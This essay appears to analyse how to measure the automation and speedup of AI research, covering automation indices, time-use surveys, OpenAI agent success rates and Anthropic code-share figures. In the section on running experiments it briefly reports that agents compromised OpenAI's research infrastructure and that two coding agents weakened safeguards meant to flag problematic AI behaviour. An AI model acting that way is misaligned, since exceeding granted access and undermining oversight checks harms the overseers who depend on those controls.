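Both lists describe AI research as people currently organise it, and some of the work exists only because people do the research. One of Owen's interviewees kept a spreadsheet of training jobs, which a team of agents might replace with a queue that no one looks at. Similarly, Epoch AI thinks AI systems may not need memos. These tasks will disappear before they reach level 5. If they stay on the list, the index could still show people doing part of AI research after it has been fully automated.

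Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would completely miss. For example, if agents found it more efficient to try thousands of small random changes than to form and test a hypothesis, the ratings for "decide" tasks might stay low because nobody had handed the choice of hypotheses over to AI, even though the company's progress no longer depended on hypotheses.

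AI also creates work for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their output. Little of this work existed a few years ago, so a list of research tasks from 2023 would have missed it. Anthropic's list can include it because the tasks were taken from July 2026. But if Anthropic keeps that list, it will go out of date, and the index will gradually describe a job that nobody does any more. If Anthropic draws a new list every few months, changes in the index will come partly from AI taking over tasks and partly from changes to the list. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same choice, since people keep changing what they buy. They usually calculate the index with both the old and new lists for a while, to see how much of a jump comes from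 the new list.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog went further, calling the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. That seems too strong if the aim is to find out how much work people still do, which matters for oversight. But the objection is serious for estimating a speedup, because agents can raise the AI-led share just by taking on new work that was never worth a researcher's time.

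### Why leading 26% of the work does not save 26% of the time

"Leads" describes how people and AI divide up a task, which doesn't determine how long the task takes. Drawing any conclusion about time from the 26% requires knowing how much supervision the AI-led work still needs, how much time AI saves on everything else, and which hours the percentage refers to.

Supervising AI agents can take a lot of time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If a task is quick, explaining it to an agent and checking the result may take longer than doing it without one.

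Time saved on the remaining work would raise the estimate. Roughly two thirds of all the work was at level 3, where AI does large chunks of each task. If AI saves even a fifth of the time there, that adds about 13 percentage points to the total saving, half of what would be saved if the AI-led work took no time.

The table below shows how much the results can differ. It starts from 100 hours of work before AI, with 26 hours in tasks now at level 4, 65 in tasks at level 3, and 9 in tasks where AI saves nothing. The savings are made up for illustration.

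| Time saved on level 4 tasks | Time saved on level 3 tasks | Hours left | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 94.8 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 10% | 80.5 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 50% | 44.1 | 2.27 |

All three rows have the same automation index. In the first row, researchers spend nearly all the time they save instructing and checking the AI. In the last row, they get more than twice as much done, and most of the time saved comes from tasks the AI doesn't lead.

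The table also assumes that the 26% refers to hours as they were before AI. Suppose coding took 40 of a project's 100 hours, and an agent now leads all of it with 10 hours of supervision from the researcher. AI then leads 40% of the project measured in the old hours, but only 14% (10 of 70) measured in the hours people work now. If better tools cut the supervision to 2 hours, the second figure falls to about 3%. An index weighted by current working time can therefore fall because AI is saving people more time.

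Counting the agents' hours gives a much larger figure. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. On that basis, AI accounted for about 86% of the hours worked at the company. Like OpenAI's count of agent workdays, this figure does not measure time saved.

How much time people save also depends on how carefully they check the AI's work. A team that skims its agents' code before approving it will save far more hours than a team that reads every line, even though both may get a 4 for the same task. The first team may lose some of those hours later if an error it missed spoils a training run.

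## How AI researchers divide their time

Estimating a speedup from automation ratings also requires knowing what share of time each activity takes, and good figures for AI researchers are scarce. The eight researchers Owen interviewed offered a few guesses. A survey METR published in May 2026 asked 349 technical workers how they split their time, but METR did not have the capacity to analyse those answers for its report. OpenAI has data on how much text its coding agents write for each kind of research work, but this does not measure how many hours people spend on it. The fullest of these breakdowns covers ordinary software work and comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which asked 484 developers at Microsoft about their working week.

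| Source | People | Date | Method | Categories | Time shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 AI researchers | Published 2024 | Interviews | Six kinds of work | Isolated guesses, such as debugging taking 70% of coding time |
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 Microsoft developers | June–July 2024 | Recall of the last five workdays | 16 activities | Communication and meetings 12%, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6%, code review 5% |
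| METR | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Survey | Work activities, with AI use in each | Collected but not reported |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's research organisation | January–August 2026 | Sorting what coding agents write | Epoch AI's six | Shares of text, not hours: code largest in January, high-level planning minimal throughout |

### Software developers at Microsoft

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and based their list of 16 activities on the answers. They then emailed 6,000 randomly chosen developers in India and the United States, none of them managers, and asked how many hours each activity had taken over the last five workdays. They converted each person's hours into percentages of that person's total.

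The five largest shares add up to 43%, which leaves 57% for the other eleven activities. If these figures were averages, the other eleven would have to average about 5.2% each, which is more than the 5% for code review, one of the top five. The figures are therefore probably medians, which don't have to add up to 100%. For example, if most developers spend no time on customer support in a given week while a few spend half the week on it, the median is zero even though the team spends many hours on support. The speedup calculation needs averages because it divides up a team's total hours. Medians would give too little weight to any activity that comes in bursts.

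By these figures, coding and debugging take about 20% of a developer's time. Owen's interviewees seemed to spend much more on them. One estimated that carrying out well-defined experiments takes up 60% of the job, though that covers more than code. Some of the gap comes from how the activities are categorized. Microsoft's developers also reported time spent tidying existing code, writing tests, setting up their tools and reviewing colleagues' code, and an AI researcher might call most of that coding. But some of the gap is probably real, since developers of a large commercial product have customer support tickets and compliance work that a small research project can do without.

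Debugging takes about 45% of the combined coding and debugging time at Microsoft, while one of Owen's interviewees guessed 70%. That researcher counted everything that happens after the code first fails as debugging. Research code may also be harder to debug, because a mistake can lower a score slightly without causing an error message.

Only 8% of the invited developers completed the survey. With 484 responses, chance errors in the averages should be small, but the developers who didn't respond may work differently. If respondents spent 12% of their time in meetings and the rest spent 15%, perhaps because people with full calendars ignore surveys, the true average would be almost 15%. More responses from the same kind of people wouldn't correct the error.

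The survey also ran while Microsoft was pushing to improve security, which could have skewed the results. Kumar and colleagues sent it out in batches over a month to smooth out unusual weeks, but this would not correct for the whole company focusing on security throughout that month.

The developers said they would ideally spend about 20% of their week coding, about 15% designing new systems, and less time in meetings than they do now. These preferences may bias their reports of the real week, since someone who resents meetings may remember them as longer than they were.

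### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's sample consisted of 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and a few others. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR recruited participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, but its staff and their contacts were much more willing to take part. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each.

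Survey participants reported how they divided their working time between activities and how much they used AI in each. METR suggests combining the two to estimate a plausible range of productivity gains for each person, as a check on the gains that people report directly. The participants are not a sample of people who build frontier models, and METR wants the survey repeated inside the major AI companies.

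The answers about time would need cleaning first. METR flagged people whose time shares added up to 150% or more even at the lowest reading of their answers, and this was by far the most common flaw in the data. Some of these people probably counted the same hour twice, for example as both coding and running experiments. METR excluded only people with more than five points for flaws, and a total of 300% or more added just two points, so someone with such a total could stay in the sample. Most of the survey's main results hardly change with a stricter or looser filter, but the filter would matter a lot for time shares.

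In METR's main results, the median speed gain was 3, and the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2, depending on which of three ways METR asked about it. The speed gain is how many times longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. The value gain is how many times more valuable their work was with AI, by whatever standard they, their team or their leadership would use.

The speed gain and the value gain can differ. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends 36 hours on normal work and four hours making a small website with AI. (METR uses a similar example.) Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, and the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speed gain is 3.9. But the researcher would never have spent three weeks on a website. Without AI, those four hours would have gone to normal work, so the value gain depends on how many hours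 of normal work the website is worth. If it is worth eight, the value gain is only 1.1.

The example also shows why time shares and speed gains must refer to the same work. The website takes 10% of the researcher's time with AI and would have taken none without it. Multiplying that 10% by a thirtyfold speed gain counts 116 hours as saved, even though nobody would have worked those hours without AI. METR had expected many people to be using AI for this kind of extra work, so it was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

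METR's questions about value were hard to answer consistently. Participants estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and also what fraction of that month's value they would have delivered without AI. METR intended the two answers to be roughly reciprocals, so that someone who answered "two months" would also answer "half", but they differed noticeably. In the remaining question, participants estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. This measure is similar to the labour speedup, which also compares a worker with AI to some amount of work done without it.

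Even the value gains may be too high. In a METR experiment in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the lowest value gains of any group in the new survey. METR leans towards thinking that knowing the result made their estimates more realistic, though they may have overcorrected or do work where AI helps less. Seven participants put their value gain at ten or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

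Participants estimated that their value gain was about 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats the salary figure as weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries from participants' employers and locations, and partly because employers receive most of the value of their employees' work.

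### What OpenAI's agents write

OpenAI measured the output of its researchers' coding agents in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word. Between January and August 2026, output grew in all six of Epoch AI's categories, including writing code, giving technical help and monitoring runs.

These figures help show what researchers delegate, but not how they spend their time. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code and a researcher spends an hour checking it. The researcher then spends two hours in a meeting about whether the experiment is worth running, and an agent writes a 1,000-token summary. Code makes up 99.5% of the tokens but only a third of the researcher's time.

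The relationship between tokens and work done also varies with the kind of work. An agent that reads fifty papers and recommends one may produce few tokens, although the same reading would take a person weeks. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes overnight produces tokens all night, but its user would have been asleep instead of doing those checks. A new model that reasons at greater length before it answers can also produce more tokens for the same job. Growth in one category could therefore mean that agents do more of that work, that people have found new uses for them, or that they produce more tokens for the same work.

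Some of OpenAI's other records come closer to measuring people's time. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where the questions have moved. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have probably saved time for both the people asking and those answering. The number of posts is a poor measure of how much time, since one question might take two minutes to answer and another a whole afternoon.

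We can't infer how researchers divide their time from how long their agents run, either. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each OpenAI researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October. That is about 46 hours a day, far more than anyone could watch. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. In its November report, OpenAI accordingly treats how researchers allocate their time as a separate input to research, alongside how much they use agents and how that usage compares with labour costs. Agent runtime could double without changing how researchers spend their day, or stay the same while they switch from writing code to checking it.

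The Rundown AI also notes that Anthropic's automation index weights tasks by human working time, so Anthropic must have estimated how many hours people spend on each of its categories. Those estimates are much closer to what the speedup calculation requires than token counts are.

### Three ways to measure working time

The cheapest method is a recall survey like Microsoft's, which asks people to estimate how they spent a recent period. People tend to forget short tasks and interruptions, and they may count overlapping activities twice. Dividing each estimate by the total, as Kumar and colleagues did, makes the percentages add up to 100% but doesn't correct these errors. Suppose someone spent 10 hours coding, 20 in meetings and 10 reading, but remembers the coding as 30 hours. The true shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, but dividing by the mistaken total of 60 hours gives 50%, 33% and 17%, so the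 error about coding also makes the shares for meetings and reading too low.

The results also depend on which week researchers are asked about, because research goes in cycles. A researcher may spend one week coding and the next watching a training run. In a large company, different teams' cycles will partly average out, except just before a major release, when much of the staff may be doing the same thing. Asking about a "typical" week avoids this problem but relies even more on memory.

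AI also makes recall harder. In discussing staff surveys, Chan and colleagues point out that people may no longer mention a task once AI has taken it over, because they have stopped thinking of it as part of their job. Surveys with old categories also have no place for new kinds of work, such as reading the logs AI systems produce, so people might spread those hours over coding, analysis and meetings in whatever way seems natural.

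People who keep time diaries write down what they are doing as they do it, so they have less to remember than in a recall survey. But keeping a diary is tedious, and busy people are likely to fill in the whole day at the end of it, or the whole week on Friday, which means relying on memory again. Keeping a diary can also change how people spend their time, since few like to record that they spent two hours on email.

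A lighter version is to ask people at random moments what they are doing. Ten researchers answering five prompts a day for 20 workdays would give 1,000 answers. If an activity takes 40% of their time, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. For an activity that takes 2%, it would be accurate to within about 0.9 points, nearly half of the share being measured. The real uncertainty would be larger, because answers from the same person on the same afternoon tend to be alike. Random prompts are therefore good for measuring common activities such as coding and meetings, but poor for measuring rare ones such as choosing a research direction.

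Activity logs record what people do on their computers, so they don't rely on people reporting their own time. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, which they call "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time-tracking app. They suggest eight categories for ordinary research work, including coding, designing experiments, running them, analysing results and meetings. Three more cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing AI's output and debugging its behaviour. Companies would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category over time. A shift of hours from ordinary work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

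Logs don't depend on memory, but like written records they miss thinking done away from the screen. Chan and colleagues also warn that time doesn't measure mental effort, so an hour of reviewing an agent's code may be more tiring than an hour of writing it. On-screen work can also be ambiguous. A researcher who looks at a graph for ten minutes may be checking that a run hasn't crashed, working out what the result means or thinking about something unrelated.

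The proposed categories would also need to change before anyone could use them to calculate speedups, because they group all review of AI output together. Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours a week and now gets the same coding done with four hours of direct work, but also spends eight hours a week reviewing AI output. If that output is all code, coding now takes 12 hours and is about 1.7 times as fast. If it is all analyses and summaries, coding takes four hours and is five times as fast. Software could distinguish these cases by giving each hour two labels, one for the activity and one for whether the researcher was working with AI.

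Running agents in parallel makes logging even harder. A researcher with four agents might glance at each several times an hour while writing an email. The log could assign each minute to whatever is on the screen, which would keep the time shares from adding up to more than 100%, but the researcher may still be thinking about the agent that just failed.

Chan and colleagues rate their proposal as moderately feasible and consider privacy a major obstacle. Employees may reasonably dislike software that watches their screens all day, especially if managers could use it to judge them. Detailed results could also reveal a company's priorities to competitors. Companies could reduce both problems by logging the activity of a few dozen volunteers for a month, asking them to fill in a recall survey, and using the differences to correct a survey of everyone else. Volunteers might not be typical, but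 the comparison would show whether people consistently overestimate the time they spend coding or forget time spent reviewing.

### Differences between roles

People who work on AI divide their time in different ways. Microsoft's sample left out managers, so its 12% for communication and meetings is probably too low for a whole organisation. Even among non-managers, the shares for coding, debugging, design, security and meetings varied widely. Kumar and colleagues suggest that differences in projects, team structure, experience and individual roles could explain this.

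Average time shares can hide differences between roles that affect the speedup. Suppose a team has equal numbers of engineers, who spend 60% of their time coding, and scientists, who spend 20%, for an average of 40%. If AI halves the time that coding takes, the engineers work about 1.43 times as fast and the scientists about 1.11 times, while using the average gives 1.25. Using the average works if people can move between the two kinds of work. If the engineers have to wait for the scientists to decide what to build, the team may work only 1.11 times as fast.

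The best approach would be to collect time shares for each role and weight them by the number of people in that role. This would also allow comparisons between companies that define "researcher" differently.

### Activities without a good figure

Figures from ordinary software work exist for coding, debugging and meetings. Microsoft's developers reported on 16 activities, which did not include running experiments or analysing the results. They spent very little time setting up monitoring and dashboards, but that is a different task from watching a training run for two weeks. "Learning new technologies" was also among the smallest categories, but AI researchers may well read more than product developers because they have to keep up with new papers.

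Time spent choosing ideas is the hardest to measure. The developers spend about 6% of their time designing new systems, but that mostly involves deciding how to build software, not which research question to pursue. Most of Owen's interviewees called planning quick, which could mean 2% of their time or 10%. That difference would matter a great deal if AI made everything else nearly instant. Even a careful diary might undercount planning, because it would record the bug someone was fixing but not the idea it prompted.

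Estimates of the time researchers spend supervising agents may go out of date fastest. Participants in METR's survey had used coding agents for an average of only seven months, and many were presumably still learning how much to check. Better models should need fewer corrections, but researchers may respond by running more agents. A company that measured supervision time in January 2026 would have needed to measure it again by August, because its researchers had started giving agents different work.

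## Evidence on coding and on running experiments

Much of the work AI researchers delegate to agents is coding, and they increasingly delegate running experiments too. Coding includes writing, debugging and reviewing programs. Running experiments means launching training runs and evaluations, monitoring them and fixing them when they break. Both are easier to delegate when feedback is quick, success is easy to test and an unnoticed error does little harm.

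### Why code is easy to hand over

A coding agent can check much of its own work. It writes a function, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, often within seconds. In the sparse attention project, the agent could test the new code by setting it to compare every word with every other word, which should give the same output as the old code. If the outputs differ, the agent can detect the problem without human help.

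Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They describe AI's output in software as comparatively easy to verify, and found that users have Codex debug, reorganise and validate code as well as write it. Easy verification also helps during training, because a program can score a model's attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of those three measures uses software tasks and another mathematics, and a computer can check the answers to both.

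Tests miss some errors, though. Suppose a mistake in the sparse code gives the model access to one word further ahead than it should. The input then includes the word the model is supposed to predict, so its score goes up. The program runs without an error message and may pass the test described above, and the team thinks it has found an excellent shortcut. Code review is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but it is harder to automate than writing code because no quick test can show that a reviewer has found every error.

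### Why running experiments is harder

Launching a run involves choosing settings, requesting chips and starting the job. Many mistakes show up immediately because they crash the job. Watching the run is mostly repetitive, but deciding how to respond when the error starts rising takes judgement, and it may take another day to see whether the decision was right. On a large run, trying every option is too expensive.

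Unnoticed errors also cost more. If a run uses 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a fault that nobody notices for ten hours wastes $20,000. A wrong setting that doesn't stop the run is worse, because it can waste the whole run and produce a false result.

An agent that repairs runs also needs access to the computing cluster, and such access has caused problems. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions a later incident report in which OpenAI said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Companies may therefore have good reason to require human approval for repairs that agents could carry out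 alone.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

The best public evidence on coding and running experiments comes from the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether the agent had succeeded at each task and estimate how long it would have taken a person. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty.

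The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover all kinds of delegated research work, including coding. According to OpenAI, between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

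Code that serves a model to users is demanding to write because it has to give the right answers to many users at once, quickly and without running out of memory. A change that works in a small test can therefore still fail in use. OpenAI uses a system of agents called Performance Factory to deal with slowdowns in ChatGPT. It says the agents find the cause of a slowdown, but that fixing it is "the hard part".

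It is less clear how good 79% is for monitoring. If 79% of the monitoring tasks involved healthy runs, an agent that always reported "no problems" could score 79% without catching any failures. OpenAI's agents are presumably much better than that, but we can't tell how much researchers can rely on them without knowing what fraction of real failures they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

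Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably overstates agents' success rate, because tasks with a clear result tend to be easier for AI. Suppose a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 20% of those. If the November figures also leave such tasks out, the true success rate would be about 40% instead of 46%.

Counting only unaided successes understates how much of the work agents can do, since a task counts as a failure if the agent needed one short reply from the researcher but did everything else. In OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, agents would have succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when people could help. But the time saved depends heavily on whether that help was a five-word answer or an hour of debugging.

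### Short tasks fail too

If agents failed at a steady rate per hour of work, agents that succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed on about 21% of six-hour tasks. They actually succeed on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, so they do better on long tasks than a steady failure rate would predict.

AI systems do worse on short tasks than the steady-failure rule predicts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites an estimate, based on benchmark scores, that the best AI can do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI found in real work, which puts the real length at about 12 minutes (and about nine minutes at Google). The steady-failure rule would put it at about 50 minutes.

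Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard. An agent can fail a ten-minute task because the request was vague or because it didn't know about a decision the team made last week. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because benchmark designers can leave out impossible tasks, while researchers sometimes delegate them by accident. Even so, OpenAI's success rates are a better basis than the benchmark estimate for working out how much time agents save at OpenAI.

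### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success rates doesn't show how much the agents improved. The effect could be large. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones throughout the year. If researchers learned to delegate more clear tasks, raising their share from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

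The tasks may also have become harder. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work that takes longer. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for this, but a three-hour task in October may still be more open-ended than a three-hour task in March. In that case, the doubling understates how much the agents improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a few hundred tasks from March and giving them to both the old and new agents.

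Why the success rate rose doesn't matter much for estimating the current speedup, because a researcher saves time either way. It does matter for forecasts, because people can only get so much better at choosing tasks. It also matters for the work researchers still keep for themselves, where the success rate would probably be lower than on the tasks they delegate.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

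OpenAI's researchers also seem to be asking one another for less technical help, since a support channel is getting fewer posts and few people attend office hours. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge. It suggests that agents are of some use in fixing broken experiments, because researchers could otherwise have kept asking their colleagues.

Some of the decline may have other causes. The restrictions after July 20 sharply reduced one kind of training, which would leave fewer runs to break, although teams also had to rebuild their workflows and may have had more questions because of it. The decline also doesn't measure a speedup, because a researcher who gets an answer from an agent in five minutes might previously have waited three hours for a colleague, but probably did other work in the meantime.

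The number of experiments is similarly hard to interpret. The average per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI says the increase is correlated with greater use of Codex but that its computing power also grew significantly. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. More chips would let researchers run more experiments even if setting up each one took as long as before.

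### Why more code does not mean faster coding

Anthropic has published much more dramatic figures. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock-market filing, says that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. On average, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also expects a drastic AI-driven acceleration soon, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), but the code figures are not necessarily evidence that it has begun.

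But AI can write 90% of the code without speeding up the work. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an agent adds 900 lines of extra tests and small tools. AI's share is now 90%, but the engineer spends just as long writing the 100 lines and also has to supervise the agent.

The two Anthropic figures also seem inconsistent if Claude's share is only 90%. If people wrote 10% of a total that had grown 45-fold, they would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as the average engineer produced in 2024, which is hard to believe. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for handwritten code not to have increased. That is still "over 90%", so both figures may be right, or they may count code in different ways.

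The 45-fold increase is also much larger than the eightfold increase that Anthropic reported for its typical engineer in the second quarter. Output may have grown a lot over the summer, but a few engineers who run huge numbers of agents can also raise an average far above the typical value. AI use is that uneven at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes.

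To calculate an activity speedup, we would need to know how long the same useful code takes to produce with and without AI. In the earlier example of the sparse attention project, a researcher used to spend ten hours writing 300 lines for one pattern of sparsity. Now an agent writes ten patterns and a set of tests, totaling 4,500 lines, and the researcher spends five hours giving instructions and reading the results. That is 15 times as much code, and 30 times as much per hour of the researcher's time. But if the project needed only one pattern, coding is only twice as fast.

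One of the other nine patterns might work better than the researcher's first choice, so they may have some value, but probably less per line than the first.

The amount of text that agents produce is an even less direct measure of speed. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Spending has also grown quickly, with median use per researcher rising 62% between September and October. OpenAI says this could reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how the models behave.

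### What the success rates imply about speed

OpenAI's success rates are more useful than code volumes because they allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a set of tasks, checks each result, and does the failed tasks by hand. Let *p* be the success rate, and let *c* be the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, as a fraction of the time the tasks would take without AI. The researcher then spends *c* + (1 − *p*) of the original time, so the speedup is 1 / (*c* + 1 − *p*). Delegating saves time only if *c* is smaller than *p*.

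The table applies this formula to OpenAI's success rates, with two assumed values for the time spent instructing and checking.

| Delegated tasks | Unaided success rate | Speedup if instructing and checking take 10% of the original time | Speedup if they take 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, March | 23% | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| 2–4 hours, October | 46% | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 4–8 hours, March | 13% | 1.03 | 0.89 |
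| 4–8 hours, October | 35% | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Inference and serving code, August–October | 25% | 1.18 | 1.00 |

By this estimate, researchers who checked carefully would have lost time by delegating long tasks in March but saved time by October. Even in October, careful checking cuts the time saved on two-to-four-hour tasks from 36% to 21%. It is also hard to avoid. The Rundown AI notes that some of the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop", and Johnston and colleagues cite research on open-source developers who had to correct their coding agents substantially.

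The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that a researcher starts again whenever an agent gets stuck. Suppose agents complete 35% of six-hour tasks alone and another 35% with help, and the researcher does the remaining 30% by hand. If instructing and checking take 36 minutes per task, and helping takes another 36 minutes when needed, the average task takes about 2.6 hours of the researcher's time instead of six, a speedup of 2.3.

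Agents succeed more often at short tasks, but explaining and checking those tasks takes up a larger share of the time. If an agent succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and each task takes three minutes to explain and check, the speedup is about 2.2.

The evidence supports a speedup of very roughly 1.1 to 2.3 times for delegated coding. The range would be lower for coding as a whole if researchers still do some of it themselves, and higher if they can check the agents' work less than assumed here without causing problems. It could also be too low for companies whose agents are better than OpenAI's.

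The evidence doesn't support any speedup estimate for running experiments. Putting the 79% success rate for monitoring into the formula would give a speedup of 2.2 to 3.2, but the formula applies only if a person can redo whatever the agent got wrong, and nobody can go back and monitor a run that has already happened. An agent might save a researcher nearly all the time spent monitoring and still not be worth using if it misses one failure that ruins a month of training.

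## Evidence on ideas, analysis, reading and coordination

None of the eight researchers Owen interviewed expected AI to take over creating hypotheses or analysing results by about 2029. By late 2026 the best models were better than experts at one part of this work, designing experiments for a problem someone else has set. They are much worse at interpreting results, and there is little evidence about how AI affects choosing problems, reading or coordination at AI companies.

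### Choosing the next experiment

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. In the sparse attention project, deciding to reduce the compute that attention uses requires strategic taste, and deciding which sparsity pattern to test next requires tactical taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the tactical kind. They wrote eight open-ended research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep these problems secret but published a similar one as an example. In it, researchers get about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and pick 500 million to train a small model that should predict good text in all nine. For instance, they have to decide how to filter out spam and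 how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu text.

The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the score. They then design the next experiment, and continue until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Since everyone has the same coding agent, differences in the results come mostly from the choice of experiments.

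Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time used in the best expert attempt divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 on the seven problems it didn't refuse to work on. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are so few problems and the results often differ enormously between them.

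A small advantage in score can produce a large multiplier, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's results are 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.95 after 20 hours to 1 after 40. A model that scores about 5% higher at every stage would reach 1 after 20 hours, giving it a multiplier of 2. This may explain why the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

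The multiplier also measures chip time rather than working time, so it isn't an activity speedup. The costs give a rough idea of the time saved. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, and if nearly all of that was salary at the stated $119 an hour, it took about 75 hours of work. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and needed no expert. But Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each problem, including a program that scores the results. If a company had to spend 30 hours preparing a problem that its own researcher could have started on immediately, designing the experiments would go about 2.5 times as fast.

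AI does worse without a scoring program. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the problems so that the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts who set the standard could also see their scores, and they might have done worse without them too.

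The models' experiments were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final entries, and none contained a new component. The more successful entries mostly combined published methods. None of the experts' entries contained a new component either, so this result doesn't show that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for invention to improve an entry.

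Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more open-ended case. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an AI safety problem, to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and reached 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power.

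The agents worked 800 hours in total, though, while two people working a normal week put in about 80, so the agents may have won by trying more things rather than choosing better ones. People also picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

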